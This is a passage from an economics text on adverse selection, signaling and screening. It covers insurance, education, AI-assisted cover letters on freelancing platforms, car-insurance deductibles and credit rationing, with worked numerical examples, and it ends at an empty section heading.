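Few insurance markets offer an experiment as convenient as Harvard's, but Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié (2000) used a test that needs only an insurer's ordinary records. They compared customers who looked the same to the insurer and were therefore offered the same policies at the same prices. If the customers who choose more cover also make more claims, they may have known something the insurer did not.

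A test for adverse selection must compare customers who look alike to the insurer. City drivers may buy more cover than rural drivers and also have more accidents, but if the insurer already charges them for the higher risk, this correlation is not evidence of hidden information. Even among similar customers, a correlation between cover and accidents does not prove adverse selection, because moral hazard would produce one too.

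Chiappori and Salanié found that inexperienced French drivers who had bought comprehensive cover had no more accidents than similar drivers with the legal minimum. This is evidence against both adverse selection and moral hazard, unless an opposing effect offset them.

Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry (2006) argued that another force offset adverse selection in American long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes. People with this insurance were no more likely to enter a nursing home than those without it. Yet people's own estimates of their chance of entering one, given in a survey, helped predict who would, even after controlling for what insurers knew. Finkelstein and McGarry's explanation was that cautious people are more likely to buy insurance and also tend to look after their health, which makes them less likely to need it. Economists call this *advantageous selection*.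 If it is strong enough, the average-cost curve slopes up instead of down, and the market can sell insurance to people for whom it costs more to provide than it is worth to them.

Hendren's *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (2013) offers another explanation. Using the same survey questions, he found that only people whom insurers would reject for their medical conditions made useful predictions. He found no significant private information among those who could buy insurance. On this account, there was no adverse selection for caution to offset, because insurers had already excluded the people who would have caused it. This explains the evidence more simply, though failing to detect private information among eligible customers does not prove that they had none.

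### Applicants nobody will insure

Between 2007 and 2009, the four largest American health insurers rejected one in seven applications from people buying their own coverage. At age 65, between 12 and 23 percent of Americans have conditions that rule out long-term care insurance. Insurers could charge these customers more, so it is odd that they refuse them instead. Rejected applicants are a higher risk, but they are far from certain to need a payout. Hendren reports that fewer than a quarter of the people long-term care insurers would reject enter a nursing home within five years.

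He answers that the insurer may lose money at any price. Someone who has had a stroke knows whether her children would look after her and whether she is willing to do the physical therapy. The insurer can read her medical record, but it cannot easily check these things. If it raises the price to cover the average stroke patient, the patients with helpful children drop out and the market begins to unravel.

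To make this precise, let *p* be a person's chance of suffering a loss of size *l*, and let *w* be her wealth. Write *u′*(*w*) for the value to her of an extra dollar when she has suffered no loss, and *u′*(*w* − *l*) for its value after a loss. Let *m* be the average chance of a loss among everyone whose risk is at least *p*. Hendren proved that no insurance can be sold profitably if, for every *p* below 1 in the group,

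*p*/(1 − *p*) × *u′*(*w* − *l*)/*u′*(*w*) ≤ *m*/(1 − *m*).

The left side is how much a person would give up in good times to receive one more dollar after a loss. The right side is what that dollar costs the insurer if everyone with the same or a higher risk also buys. Suppose a person's own chance of a loss is 20 percent and the average for people at or above her risk is 30 percent. The odds are 0.25 and 0.43, so she will buy only if a dollar matters about 1.71 times as much to her after a loss as before it, which means accepting a markup of 71 percent over the fair price for her own risk. The market fails completely when nobody in the group will accept the markup they face.

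Hendren calls this markup an implicit tax. He estimated that for a market to exist, rejected applicants would have to be willing to pay an implicit tax of 82 percent for long-term care insurance, 66 percent for disability insurance and 42 percent for life insurance. For people whom insurers accept, the estimates were smaller and not statistically different from zero. His suggested reason is that healthy people are much alike, while sick people differ from one another in ways an insurer cannot observe. This would also explain why companies that sell annuities, which pay an income until death, do not reject applicants. They lose money on people who live unusually long, and few people have private reasons to expect that.

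The correlation test cannot detect this kind of failure, because people without policies make no claims. A market that has unraveled completely also has no prices or contracts to study. Hendren could study the missing market because the survey had asked both insured and uninsured people about their own risks.

Herbst and Hendren (2024), in *Opportunity Unraveled*, used survey answers in a similar way to ask why students cannot pay for college by selling a share of their future earnings. Such a contract would suit someone who fears a low-paid career, but students who expect to earn a lot would find it expensive. Herbst and Hendren estimated that a typical student would have to repay $1.64 in present value for every $1 of financing for the investor to overcome adverse selection. Students were not willing to accept those terms, even after allowing for their dislike of risk. Herbst and Hendren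 judged moral hazard, mistaken beliefs and the availability of ordinary loans less likely to explain why these contracts are missing.

### What keeps a market going

Large gains from trade and weak private information can keep a market open without help. Insurers can also use underwriting, which means assessing applicants before accepting them, to exclude people whose private information would cause problems. Employers' plans often have to accept everyone at the same price, so they depend more on subsidies and habit.

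Cutler and Zeckhauser compared Harvard with the agency that buys insurance for Massachusetts state and local employees. The agency also offered a generous plan alongside HMOs, and sicker people were more likely to choose the generous plan. After adjustment for age and sex, the plan's members aged 45 to 64 had heart attacks almost twice as often as HMO members. But the state paid 90 percent of the premium for whichever plan an employee chose, and 85 percent from 1995. The generous plan's family premium was about $2,500 higher, but the employee paid only about $600 more. The plan covered about 30 percent of employees in the early 1990s and still covered 27 percent in 1997.

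Inertia also helped, because only about 2 percent of the generous plan's members moved to an HMO each year, although those who did were cheaper than average to insure. The agency also controlled the plan's costs, for example by hiring a specialist company to manage mental health care, after which annual spending on that care fell from $25 million to $10 million. But the subsidy weakened price competition. When an employer pays 90 percent of the premium, an insurer that charges a dollar more costs the employee only ten cents, so the insurer has less reason to keep its premium low. HMO premiums fell by 2.9 percent a year for the state between 1994 and 1996, while they fell by 9.7 percent a year at Harvard.

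Subsidies can also slow a spiral without stopping it. Frech and Smith (2015), in *Anatomy of a Slow-Motion Health Insurance Death Spiral*, traced a plan that Prudential closed to new customers in 1981. The insurer had checked members' health when they joined, but some later fell ill, others found cheaper cover elsewhere, and no healthy newcomers replaced them. Prudential limited the premium increases and covered part of the losses, so the plan still existed 28 years later. For a man in Los Angeles who was 32 in 1980, the annual premium rose from $526 to $117,361 in 2009. His age accounted for only about a threefold increase. By 2008, just 681 policies remained nationwide. Frech and Smith had worked as consultants for customers who were suing Prudential, but the premiums come mainly from the company's rate tables and filings. They note that documented death spirals are rare.

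Even when people stay insured, adverse selection can reduce the number of companies competing for them. Kong, Layton and Shepard (2023), in *Adverse Selection and (un)Natural Monopoly in Insurance Markets*, studied a subsidized market for low-income people in Massachusetts. When an insurer cut its price by $1, its average cost per member also fell by about $1, because healthy people were the most willing to switch for a lower premium. Each insurer therefore had a strong reason to undercut the others, until some could no longer cover their costs. In their simulations, only one insurer survived unless the state intervened, for example by moving money from insurers with healthy members to those with sick ones. The simulations depend on their model of how insurers set prices, but the cost changes come from the market's records.

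Insurers can also keep a plan profitable by making it less attractive to sick people. Geruso and Layton (2017), in *Selection in Health Insurance Markets and Its Policy Remedies*, describe two identical plans that both offer poor cancer cover because each plan's insurer fears that better cover would attract expensive patients. Everyone has insurance, and neither plan has sicker members than the other, so comparing their claims would reveal no selection. Yet nobody can buy good cancer cover, including healthy people who would pay for it. The curves of Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen don't measure this loss because they are drawn for a fixed set of policies.

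## Job applicants: signaling by education and by cover letter

A healthy person would gain from convincing an insurer that she is healthy, but a sick applicant can make the same claim just as easily, so the insurer learns nothing from it. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what happens when people with better hidden quality can do something to set themselves apart. His example was a worker who goes to school before looking for a job. This is *signaling*, a costly act by the informed side that reveals its type because the act costs worse types more.

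### Schooling that teaches nothing

Suppose less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. Each worker knows which kind he is. Employers can't tell, but they can see his schooling, and competition makes them pay each worker what they expect him to produce. Suppose also that schooling doesn't raise anyone's output. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that Spence assumed this to isolate the effect of the signal. An amount *y* of schooling costs a less able worker *y* in money, time and effort, and an able worker *y*/2.

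Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling is able and that nobody else is. They pay 2 to the first group and 1 to the second. A less able worker who went to school would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he gets without it. An able worker keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 he would get without it. Only the able go to school, which confirms the employers' belief. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium* because the two types of worker choose different amounts of schooling, so employers can tell them apart.

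By the same reasoning, any required level *y\** from 1 to 2 separates the able from the less able. The less able stay out of school when 2 − *y\** ≤ 1, so *y\** must be at least 1. The able go to school when 2 − *y\**/2 ≥ 1, so *y\** can be at most 2.

Many equilibria are possible because employers' beliefs help create the evidence that confirms them. If employers require 1.8, no able worker stops at 1.2, and employers never find out that 1.2 would have been enough. Spence noticed that employers could therefore hold different beliefs about men and women. Suppose they require 1 from men and 1.8 from women. Able men then keep 1.5 while equally able women keep 1.1, and no employer hires anyone whose work contradicts the belief.

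### When the able lose too

Now suppose that 60 percent of workers are able. If nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone the average output of 1.6.

| Schooling required | Able worker keeps | Less able worker keeps | Cost of schooling per worker, averaged over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

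The less able always lose from signaling, because it lets employers identify them. Here the able lose as well, even at the lowest level of schooling that sets them apart. An able worker cannot avoid this loss by skipping school, because employers would then pay him 1, not 1.6. In a case like this, even a small tax on schooling could help both types, for reasons that the Greenwald–Stiglitz theorem generalizes.

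The result depends on the share of able workers. If only 30 percent were able, the common wage would be 1.3, and able workers would be better off with any required level below 1.4. Signaling can also keep them in the market. Suppose each able worker could earn 1.4 by working for himself. At a common wage of 1.3, able workers would leave, as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's model, and the wage would fall to 1. With a required level of 1, they keep 1.5 and stay.

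### Which required level survives

In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the *intuitive criterion*, a way to choose among such equilibria based on what employers should think when an applicant does something unexpected.

Suppose the required level is 1.5 units of schooling, and someone applies with 1.2. A less able worker would not do this, because he would keep only 0.8 even if employers believed he was able, and he can keep 1 by staying out of school. An able worker keeps 1.25 with 1.5 units and would keep 1.4 with 1.2 if employers believed him. Employers should therefore conclude that the applicant is able and pay him 2. Once they do, no able worker will get 1.5 units. The same argument rules out every required level above 1. It does not rule out 1 itself, because a less able worker would also choose a lower level, such as 0.9, if that earned him a wage of 2.

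The criterion also rules out the *pooling equilibrium*, in which nobody goes to school and employers cannot tell the types apart. When 60 percent of workers are able, everybody earns 1.6. A less able worker who got 0.7 units of education would keep at most 1.3, while an able worker could keep 1.65. Employers should therefore treat an applicant with 0.7 units as able, which gives able workers a reason to get the education, so the common wage cannot last. The criterion selects the lowest level of education that separates the types, even though both types would prefer the pooling equilibrium.

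This last step is doubtful because it assumes that a less able worker compares 1.3 with the old wage of 1.6. If all the able workers bought schooling, employers would pay those without it only 1, and the less able would want the 0.7 units as well. Employers who anticipated this might not be convinced by the first applicant. The Academy cites a different argument, by Riley, who showed in 1975 that the cheapest separating equilibrium is the only signaling equilibrium that survives when employers experiment with the wages they offer.

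### Testing the value of a certificate

In reality, schools also teach things, and people who stay longer may have been more capable to begin with, so higher pay for educated workers doesn't show that education is a signal. In a later survey, Spence listed the size of signaling effects, "if any", as an open question, especially for education. The cleanest tests compare people who have learned the same amount but hold different certificates.

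Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, studied a certificate that American high school dropouts can earn by passing an exam. States set different passing standards, so the same scores earned the certificate in some states but not in others. People with equal scores should have similar skills, so any difference in their pay, after adjusting for general differences between the states, should come from the certificate. The certificate raised earnings by 10 to 19 percent for young white dropouts, but the study found no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts.

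In *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, Clark and Martorell (2014) compared students who barely passed the exit exam required for a diploma with students who barely failed it. Students whose scores differ by a point or two have similar abilities, but those points can decide whether they graduate. Clark and Martorell found little evidence that the diploma itself raised earnings.

The two findings are compatible, because a certificate's value depends on how much it adds to what employers already know. Someone who has spent twelve years in school has shown persistence even without a diploma, while a dropout may have little besides a certificate to show employers. Employers may also not check whether an applicant graduated, or they may soon learn how well he works. Neither study tested these explanations against each other.

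Both designs hold learning constant, so they cannot show how much of the reward for an extra year of school comes from learning and how much from signaling. In Spence's model the costly signal is the schooling itself, and Clark and Martorell compared students who had done about the same amount of it. Their result is evidence against a large return to the diploma itself, at least for students near the passing mark. It provides little evidence about the signaling value of a university degree.

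### Pitches written with ChatGPT

A good job application also takes knowledge and effort, although far less than a diploma. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot can do much of the work. In 2023 they recruited 343 writers. Some had worked in data science or management consulting and wrote cover letters to employers. Others had been entrepreneurs in retail or education and wrote pitches to investors. Everyone wrote once about a field they knew and once about a field they didn't, and could then revise both texts with ChatGPT. About 800 evaluators with experience of hiring or investing estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. The evaluators knew whether ChatGPT had been available.

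The evaluators rated the pitches 4 to 6 percent higher when writers could use ChatGPT, but their screening errors rose by 4 to 9 percent. They also said they would pay 6 to 9 percent more (a little over $2 on top of about $37) for costlier evidence, such as a background check on an applicant or market research on a business idea.

The range for screening errors in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* combines two measures. The evaluators' uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities they gave, rose by about 4 percent. The squared gap between those probabilities and the truth rose by 8 or 9 percent on a logarithmic scale, which gives extra weight to changes among small errors. On the ordinary scale, the gap rose from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. With ChatGPT, the share of judgments that were confident and right fell from 22 to 19 percent, and the share that were confident and wrong fell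 from 17 to 16 percent. The evaluators clearly became less sure, but the evidence that they became less accurate is weaker.

The evaluators were not very accurate even without ChatGPT. Half the writers were experts, so an evaluator who answered "50 percent" every time would have had an average squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' error with or without ChatGPT. Experts wrote somewhat better pitches, but the evaluators drew stronger conclusions from the pitches than was justified.

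In Cowgill and colleagues' model, a writing tool could also make screening easier. A pitch's quality is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, any boost from AI and random noise. Pitches become more alike if novices get a somewhat larger boost than experts, but if experts get a much larger boost, the pitches differ more and the experts are easier to spot. Across all writers, the covariance between expertise and the boost was −0.012, which means that novices gained slightly more, though this estimate was only marginally significant.

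The covariance was −0.034 for writers from English-speaking countries and +0.056 for the rest. One possible reason is that someone who has spent a career in education knows the English names of the relevant software and methods even if her general English is weak, so she can direct the chatbot better in her own field than in an unfamiliar one. On the logarithmic measure, evaluators' errors about writers from non-English-speaking countries fell relative to their errors about English speakers, but the corresponding difference in evaluators' uncertainty was not significant.

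*Labor Market Signals* (2026), accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, reports two field experiments with cover letters. It found that language models helped weaker applicants most, as in the pooled results of Cowgill and colleagues. The better letters did not bring more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

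### Cover letters on a freelancing platform

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a market where workers were already using these tools. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers from around the world reply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert examined about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18 on how closely they addressed the job and on their general quality. Tailored passages earned no points if the worker had copied the proposal from an earlier application.

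Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. The average worker spent only about a minute and a half between opening the job post and applying, but when the same worker spent longer, the proposal usually scored higher. Workers who had spent longer were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating, and each extra point on the proposal's score was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of such a rating. An employer could therefore learn about a worker from a tailored proposal even though she had no other use for it.

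In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote a tailored proposal with one click. By the spring and summer of 2024, scoring one standard deviation higher on a proposal was worth about $15, down from $26. A higher score no longer predicted that a job would get a five-star rating, though the time a worker spent on the proposal still did. Employers could not see that time, and among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower on average.

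These estimates come from records of actual behavior, not from an experiment. Ratings exist only for workers whom employers hired. Other things changed too, including the average number of applications per job, which more than doubled.

Good writing may also help an employer directly, by making a suitable worker's skills easier to understand. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton found in another online labor market that help with writing improved workers' job prospects without making employers less satisfied. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, however, employers were willing to pay more for tailored proposals but showed no significant willingness to pay for generally well-written ones. That fits the signaling explanation better, because a worker can polish one text and send it to every employer, while tailoring takes effort each time.

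### The difference in cost

Proposals written with Freelancer.com's tool averaged 11.9 points on this measure, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Scores also varied more than before, with a standard deviation of 4.6 instead of 3.0. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could infer less about the worker from the difference.

Spence's model shows why. Here *y* is the quality of a proposal, and the other numbers are unchanged. Applicants gain 1, the difference between the two wages, if they convince an employer that they are able. A required quality separates the types only if reaching it costs less able applicants at least 1 and able applicants at most 1. When those costs are *y* and *y*/2, any required quality from 1 to 2 meets that condition.

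Lower writing costs do not break the signal by themselves. If a tool cut the cost of quality to a tenth for both groups, employers could require a quality between 10 and 20, and able workers would still spend 0.5 to reach the lowest quality that separates them from the less able. But the quality of a short proposal has a limit. If that limit were 5, reaching it would cost a less able worker only 0.5, and he would pay it, so the signal would fail. It also fails if the tool gives everybody the best possible proposal for free, because the less able can then match any quality employers could require.

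Some of the difference in effort may remain. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used data from the same platform and found that workers submitted most AI-written letters with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about two thirds of the average chance for AI-assisted applications. The editing may have improved the letters, but workers may also edit more when a job suits them.

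### A simulated market and the real one

Records of scores and hires don't show how able the hired workers were, so Galdin and Silbert estimated this with a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. They then simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of the ability range 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent. The workers' total gain from the market fell by 4 percent, while employers gained slightly, because lower wages more than made up for the lower ability of the workers they hired.

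Part of the reason is that able workers tended to need higher pay to take a job. Without proposals, employers relied more on price, and the cheapest workers were less able on average. Workers' reputations and other visible traits helped little, since they explained only about 3 percent of the estimated variation in ability.

Galdin and Silbert's simulation assumes Spence's cost condition, that effort is easier for abler workers, and infers each worker's ability largely from his effort, so its results cannot confirm the condition. The simulation also removes the signal completely, but in the actual market a better proposal still had some value in 2024.

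Cui and colleagues studied the first five months after the tool's launch, using applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. Access made letters more tailored, especially for workers who had previously tailored them least. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations started by the employer) fell by 52 percent. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired in the same fields.

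They found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages. This doesn't rule out the simulated change in who gets hired, because employers could fill the same number of jobs at the same wages with less able people. The finding doesn't support the simulated fall in wages, but five months may be too short for one to appear.

Employers could also use the platform's reputation score, which is based on a worker's past jobs, though the simulation gave them little reason to do so. The correlation between callbacks and this score rose by 22 percent. A chatbot cannot produce a record of completed work, and able workers who have just joined don't have one. Before the tool, they could make up for having no reviews by spending two minutes on a careful proposal.

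## Insurance deductibles: screening by the uninformed side

In Spence's model, able workers act first by going to school before they meet an employer. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, asked what the uninformed side can do. Their insurers cannot see a customer's risk, but they can offer several policies and let each customer pick one. Offering a menu of contracts so that different types sort themselves is called *screening*. The usual tool in insurance is the deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears.

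### A menu for two risks

Suppose every customer has wealth of 100 and may lose 75 of it. High-risk customers suffer the loss with probability 0.4 and low-risk customers with probability 0.2, and customers know which kind they are. Each customer's satisfaction is the square root of their final wealth, so they dislike risk. Without insurance, a low-risk customer has an average satisfaction of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, the same as with a guaranteed wealth of 81. His average wealth is 85, so he would pay up to 4 more than his expected loss to be fully insured.

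If insurers could see each customer's risk, competition would make them sell everyone full cover at cost. High-risk customers would pay 30 and keep 70, while low-risk customers would pay 15 and keep 85. But insurers can't see the risk, so high-risk customers would also ask for the cheaper policy, and insurers would lose 15 on each of them.

An insurer can still offer the low-risk rate, 0.2 per unit of cover, if it limits how much cover people can buy at that rate. A high risk who buys an amount *b* ends up with 100 − 0.2*b* if she has no loss and 25 + 0.8*b* if she has one. She prefers full cover for 30, or is indifferent, as long as

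0.6 × √(100 − 0.2*b*) + 0.4 × √(25 + 0.8*b*) ≤ √70.

The largest *b* that satisfies this is about 16.2. Insurers therefore offer full cover for a premium of 30, and 16.2 of cover, with a deductible of almost 59, for a premium of 3.24. High risks take the first policy, low risks take the second, and each policy breaks even.

With the small policy, a low risk is as well off as he would be with a certain 82.84. This gives him less than half of the gain of 4 that full insurance would bring. High risks get nothing from his going without full cover, since they would keep 70 even if there were no low risks in the market. If high risks revealed that they were high risks, low risks could have full cover and nobody would be worse off, but no high risk has a reason to reveal it.

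The deductible separates low-risk from high-risk customers, much as schooling separates workers of different ability in Spence's model. Going without a unit of cover hurts a high-risk customer twice as often as a low-risk one, so a low-risk customer can distinguish himself by accepting less cover.

### Why a shared policy does not last

If there are few high risks, low risks might do better by sharing a policy with them. Suppose one customer in ten is a high risk. Full cover then costs each customer 16.50 and leaves them with 83.50, which both groups prefer to the separate policies.

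However, a rival can offer 65 of cover for 13.50. Customers who switch give up 10 of cover and save 3. Low risks gain by switching because they would need the extra cover only one time in five. High risks would need it two times in five, so they stay. The rival expects claims of 13 per customer and earns 0.50 on each. The first insurer is left with the high risks, who each pay 16.50 and claim 30 on average.

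Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that a rival can draw only the low-risk customers away from any policy that both groups buy. Low-risk customers will always give up more cover than high-risk customers for the same cut in premium, so some policy with slightly less cover and a lower premium will attract only the low-risk group.

### A market that cannot settle

The pair of separate policies is therefore the only possible equilibrium, but it fails too when one customer in ten is high risk. An insurer could offer everyone full cover for 16.80. That leaves each customer with 83.20, so both groups would buy, and the insurer would earn 0.30 per customer on average. Another insurer could then attract its low-risk customers with a smaller policy, as before. Whatever policies are on sale, a newcomer can profit by offering something else, so the market has no equilibrium.

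If *s* is the share of high risks, full cover for everyone costs 15 + 15*s*. Low risks prefer it to their small policy if it costs less than 17.16, which requires *s* to be below about 14 percent. A shared policy with partial cover can displace the separate policies at shares up to about 19 percent.

An insurer that sells two policies together can do so as long as high risks make up no more than about 26 percent of customers. If they make up 20 percent, for example, it could let customers choose between full cover for 26.50 and 30.5 of cover for 6.98. It would lose 3.50 on each high risk and make about 0.88 on each low risk, and there are four low risks for every high risk. Both groups would be slightly better off than with the original pair, which raises the question of whether separation is constrained Pareto efficient.

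Sharing a policy is also more attractive when the two groups have similar risks, because the subsidy is then small, and when people strongly dislike risk, because going without cover then hurts more. Rothschild and Stiglitz report John Riley's result that an equilibrium never exists if accident risks vary continuously across otherwise identical customers, since some customers are always similar enough to gain from sharing a policy. Real risks probably vary in this way, yet insurance markets exist, so economists have looked for something wrong with the definition of equilibrium.

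### What insurers expect of their rivals

In Rothschild and Stiglitz's definition, an insurer that offers a new policy expects other insurers to leave theirs unchanged. Charles Wilson assumed instead that rivals withdraw any policy the newcomer makes unprofitable. The earlier offer of 65 of cover for 13.50 draws the low risks away from the shared policy, which then loses money. Under Wilson's assumption, rivals withdraw it and the high risks move to the newcomer too, whose average claims rise to 14.30, so it makes a loss. An insurer that foresees this does not make the offer, so a shared policy can last. Hajime Miyazaki assumed the same foresight but let insurers sell menus in which one policy subsidizes another.

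Riley assumed that rivals respond to a new offer by adding policies. An insurer considering full cover for everyone at 16.80 would then expect a rival to attract its low-risk customers, so it doesn't make the offer and the separate policies remain.

Rothschild and Stiglitz called Wilson's concept a "peculiar halfway house" because his firms can drop policies in response to a newcomer but cannot add any. They also doubted that a single firm in a competitive market would worry about how other firms react to it. This second objection also applies to Riley's concept.

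*Perfect Competition in Markets with Adverse Selection* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2017) does not require insurers to have such foresight. Insurers take prices as given, and the price of each policy equals the average cost of the people who buy it. A policy that nobody buys has no average cost, so this condition cannot determine its price. Suppose such a policy is priced at $1,100 and customers would begin to buy it below $1,000. If those customers would cost $1,500 each, it makes sense that nobody sells the policy. If they would cost $500, an insurer could enter and profit, so the situation cannot be an equilibrium. To make this precise, Azevedo and Gottlieb add a few imaginary customers who buy every policy and never claim, then let their number shrink toward zero.

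Azevedo and Gottlieb proved that an equilibrium of this kind exists under mild conditions, even when customers differ in several ways at once. In the two-risk example it consists of the separate policies. The offer of full cover for 16.80 does not break this equilibrium, because it is profitable only if it attracts a large part of the market. Azevedo and Gottlieb have in mind many small insurers, none of which can serve that many people or turn customers away. They concede that this justification is "relatively brittle", since small changes to such models can produce very different results.

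All these models also assume an insurer knows how much cover its customers hold in total. Otherwise, a high risk could buy small policies from five insurers and be fully covered at half her fair price. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that many real policies prevent this by paying only for losses that no other policy covers. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko instead let insurers and customers decide what to disclose about purchases. They find that there is then always an equilibrium, in which everyone buys the shared policy that low risks like best, and high risks add undisclosed cover at their own rate until they are fully insured.

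The table applies these ideas to the example in which one person in ten is a high risk. The last two columns give the certain wealth that each group would value as much as its insurance.

| Concept | High risks buy | Low risks buy | Worth to high risks | Worth to low risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley; Azevedo and Gottlieb | full cover for 30 | 16.2 for 3.24 | 70.0 | 82.8 |
| Wilson | 56.2 for 12.37 | 56.2 for 12.37 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
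| Miyazaki | full cover for 20.74 | 53.3 for 11.69 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| Stiglitz and colleagues | 56.2 for 12.37, plus 18.8 for 7.51 | 56.2 for 12.37 | 80.1 | 83.7 |

In the first row, low risks get 16.2 of cover whether high risks are one in ten or one in a million, but they get the full 75 if there are no high risks. Azevedo and Gottlieb acknowledge this oddity and attribute it partly to the assumption that only two types of customer exist. That seems reasonable, but it also means that the two-type example is a poor guide to how much cover people in a real market would lose.

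Their own calibrated model of health insurance has customers who differ in four ways. They used it to simulate a rule requiring everyone to buy a plan that covers at least 60 percent of expenses. Healthy people who had chosen less cover moved into the 60 percent plan, which lowered its price. Some people with more cover then switched to it, and about 85 percent of customers ended up with the minimum. The rule still made consumers considerably better off overall.

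### Deductibles in Israel

The models differ on prices and amounts, but in all of them except Wilson's shared policy, high-risk customers buy more cover. Cohen (2002), in *Asymmetric Information and Learning*, tested this with an Israeli car insurer's records of 216,524 policies from 1995 to 1999. She had all the insurer's information about each customer and the menu it offered them.

The menu had four deductibles. The "regular" one was half the customer's regular premium, up to about $350. Customers could pay more for a deductible 40 percent lower, or pay less for one 1.8 or 2.6 times as high. Fewer than 2 percent chose a high deductible, so Cohen compared the customers who chose the low deductible with those who chose the regular one.

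Twenty-eight percent of customers with a low deductible made at least one claim, compared with 21 percent of those with the regular one. Part of this gap arises because a low deductible lets people claim for smaller accidents. Cohen therefore counted only claims larger than the regular deductible. Customers with a low deductible still averaged 0.23 of these, compared with 0.18 for the others. The difference remained after she controlled for driver and car characteristics, and when she counted only claims at least twice as large as the regular deductible.

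So the menu sorted customers by risk, but much less sharply than in the theory. Most people in both groups made no claim. Some may have chosen a low deductible because they were more cautious about money, which would not make them more expensive to insure.

Cohen could not rule out moral hazard, but it does not readily explain why the link between low deductibles and accidents appeared only among customers who had driven for at least three years before joining the insurer. New drivers have had little chance to learn how risky they are. The link also weakened the longer customers stayed with the insurer, and eventually disappeared, as one would expect if the insurer was also learning how risky they were.

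Israeli insurers did not share claims records, so customers could leave a poor record behind by switching insurers. Customers with poor records were more likely to leave, and new customers under-reported their past claims.

Whether a study finds a link between risk and cover may depend on how it measures cover. In *The Importance of the Choice of Test for Finding Evidence*, Donnelly, Englund and Nielsen studied Danish car insurance and found a significant link when they measured cover relative to the premium, but none when they measured it in money.

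Health insurers can screen without a deductible by choosing which hospitals and drugs to cover. Geruso and Layton describe poor cancer cover as one case, and they see the same incentive with drugs that suppress the immune system, because American patients who take these for conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis cost more than $30,000 a year, far more than their premium. One study they cite found that about 55 percent of plans on the state insurance exchanges included no more than 70 percent of the hospitals in their area. Geruso and Layton caution that a short list doesn't prove screening, because many customers may prefer a cheap plan with fewer hospitals.

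### Why lenders refuse borrowers

A lender faces a similar problem, because borrowers know better than the lender how likely they are to repay. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) showed why charging more interest to cover this risk can backfire.

Suppose firms want to borrow 100 each and have no other assets. Three quarters of them have a safe project that returns 120 for certain. The others have a risky project that returns 180 half the time and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 20 percent, every firm is willing to borrow. The safe firms always repay the 120 they owe and the risky firms repay it half the time, so the bank receives 105 per loan on average.

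At 21 percent interest, the safe firms drop out. The risky firms still apply, because they keep whatever is left if they succeed and lose nothing if they fail. The bank's average receipts fall to 60.50 for every 100 it lends. Even at 80 percent, the highest rate these firms could pay, it would receive only 90.

The bank therefore charges 20 percent, even if more firms apply than it has money for. It turns some of them away, although they look exactly like those it accepts. A rejected firm could offer to pay 25 percent, but the bank would conclude from the offer that the firm's project was risky. Economists call this *credit rationing*. If the bank attracts more deposits, it makes more loans at the same rate, until every applicant has one.

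Higher interest can also change what a borrower does with the money. Suppose a firm borrows 100 and can choose between a 90 percent chance of 160 and a 50 percent chance of 192. If it owes an amount *R*, its expected profit is 0.9 × (160 − *R*) from the first project and 0.5 × (192 − *R*) from the second. These are equal when *R* is 120. Once the interest rate passes 20 percent, the firm switches to the second project, and the bank's expected receipts fall from 108 to about 60. This is moral hazard, but the bank responds in the same way, by keeping the rate down and refusing some applicants.

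Asking for more collateral may not help either. It reduces the bank's loss on a given loan, but wealthy people can offer the most collateral, and they tend to be more willing to take risks. Stiglitz and Weiss gave conditions under which this effect lowers the bank's return. They did not claim that lenders always ration credit. In some versions of their model, firms that are refused at a low rate can borrow at a much higher one.

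A more serious objection is that firms could sell shares instead of borrowing. Stiglitz (1995), in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing*, notes later work showing that rationing would then disappear from the 1981 model. In the model's main version, all projects have the same expected return and differ only in risk. A lender cares about the risk because it bears losses when projects fail but gets no share of the extra profit when they succeed, while a shareholder gets a share of both. Shares would not solve the problem in the example with 120 and 180, though, because the risky projects there also have a lower expected return, 90 instead of 120, so an investor would still care which firms were selling.

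## Workers hired unseen: the Greenwald–Stiglitz theorem

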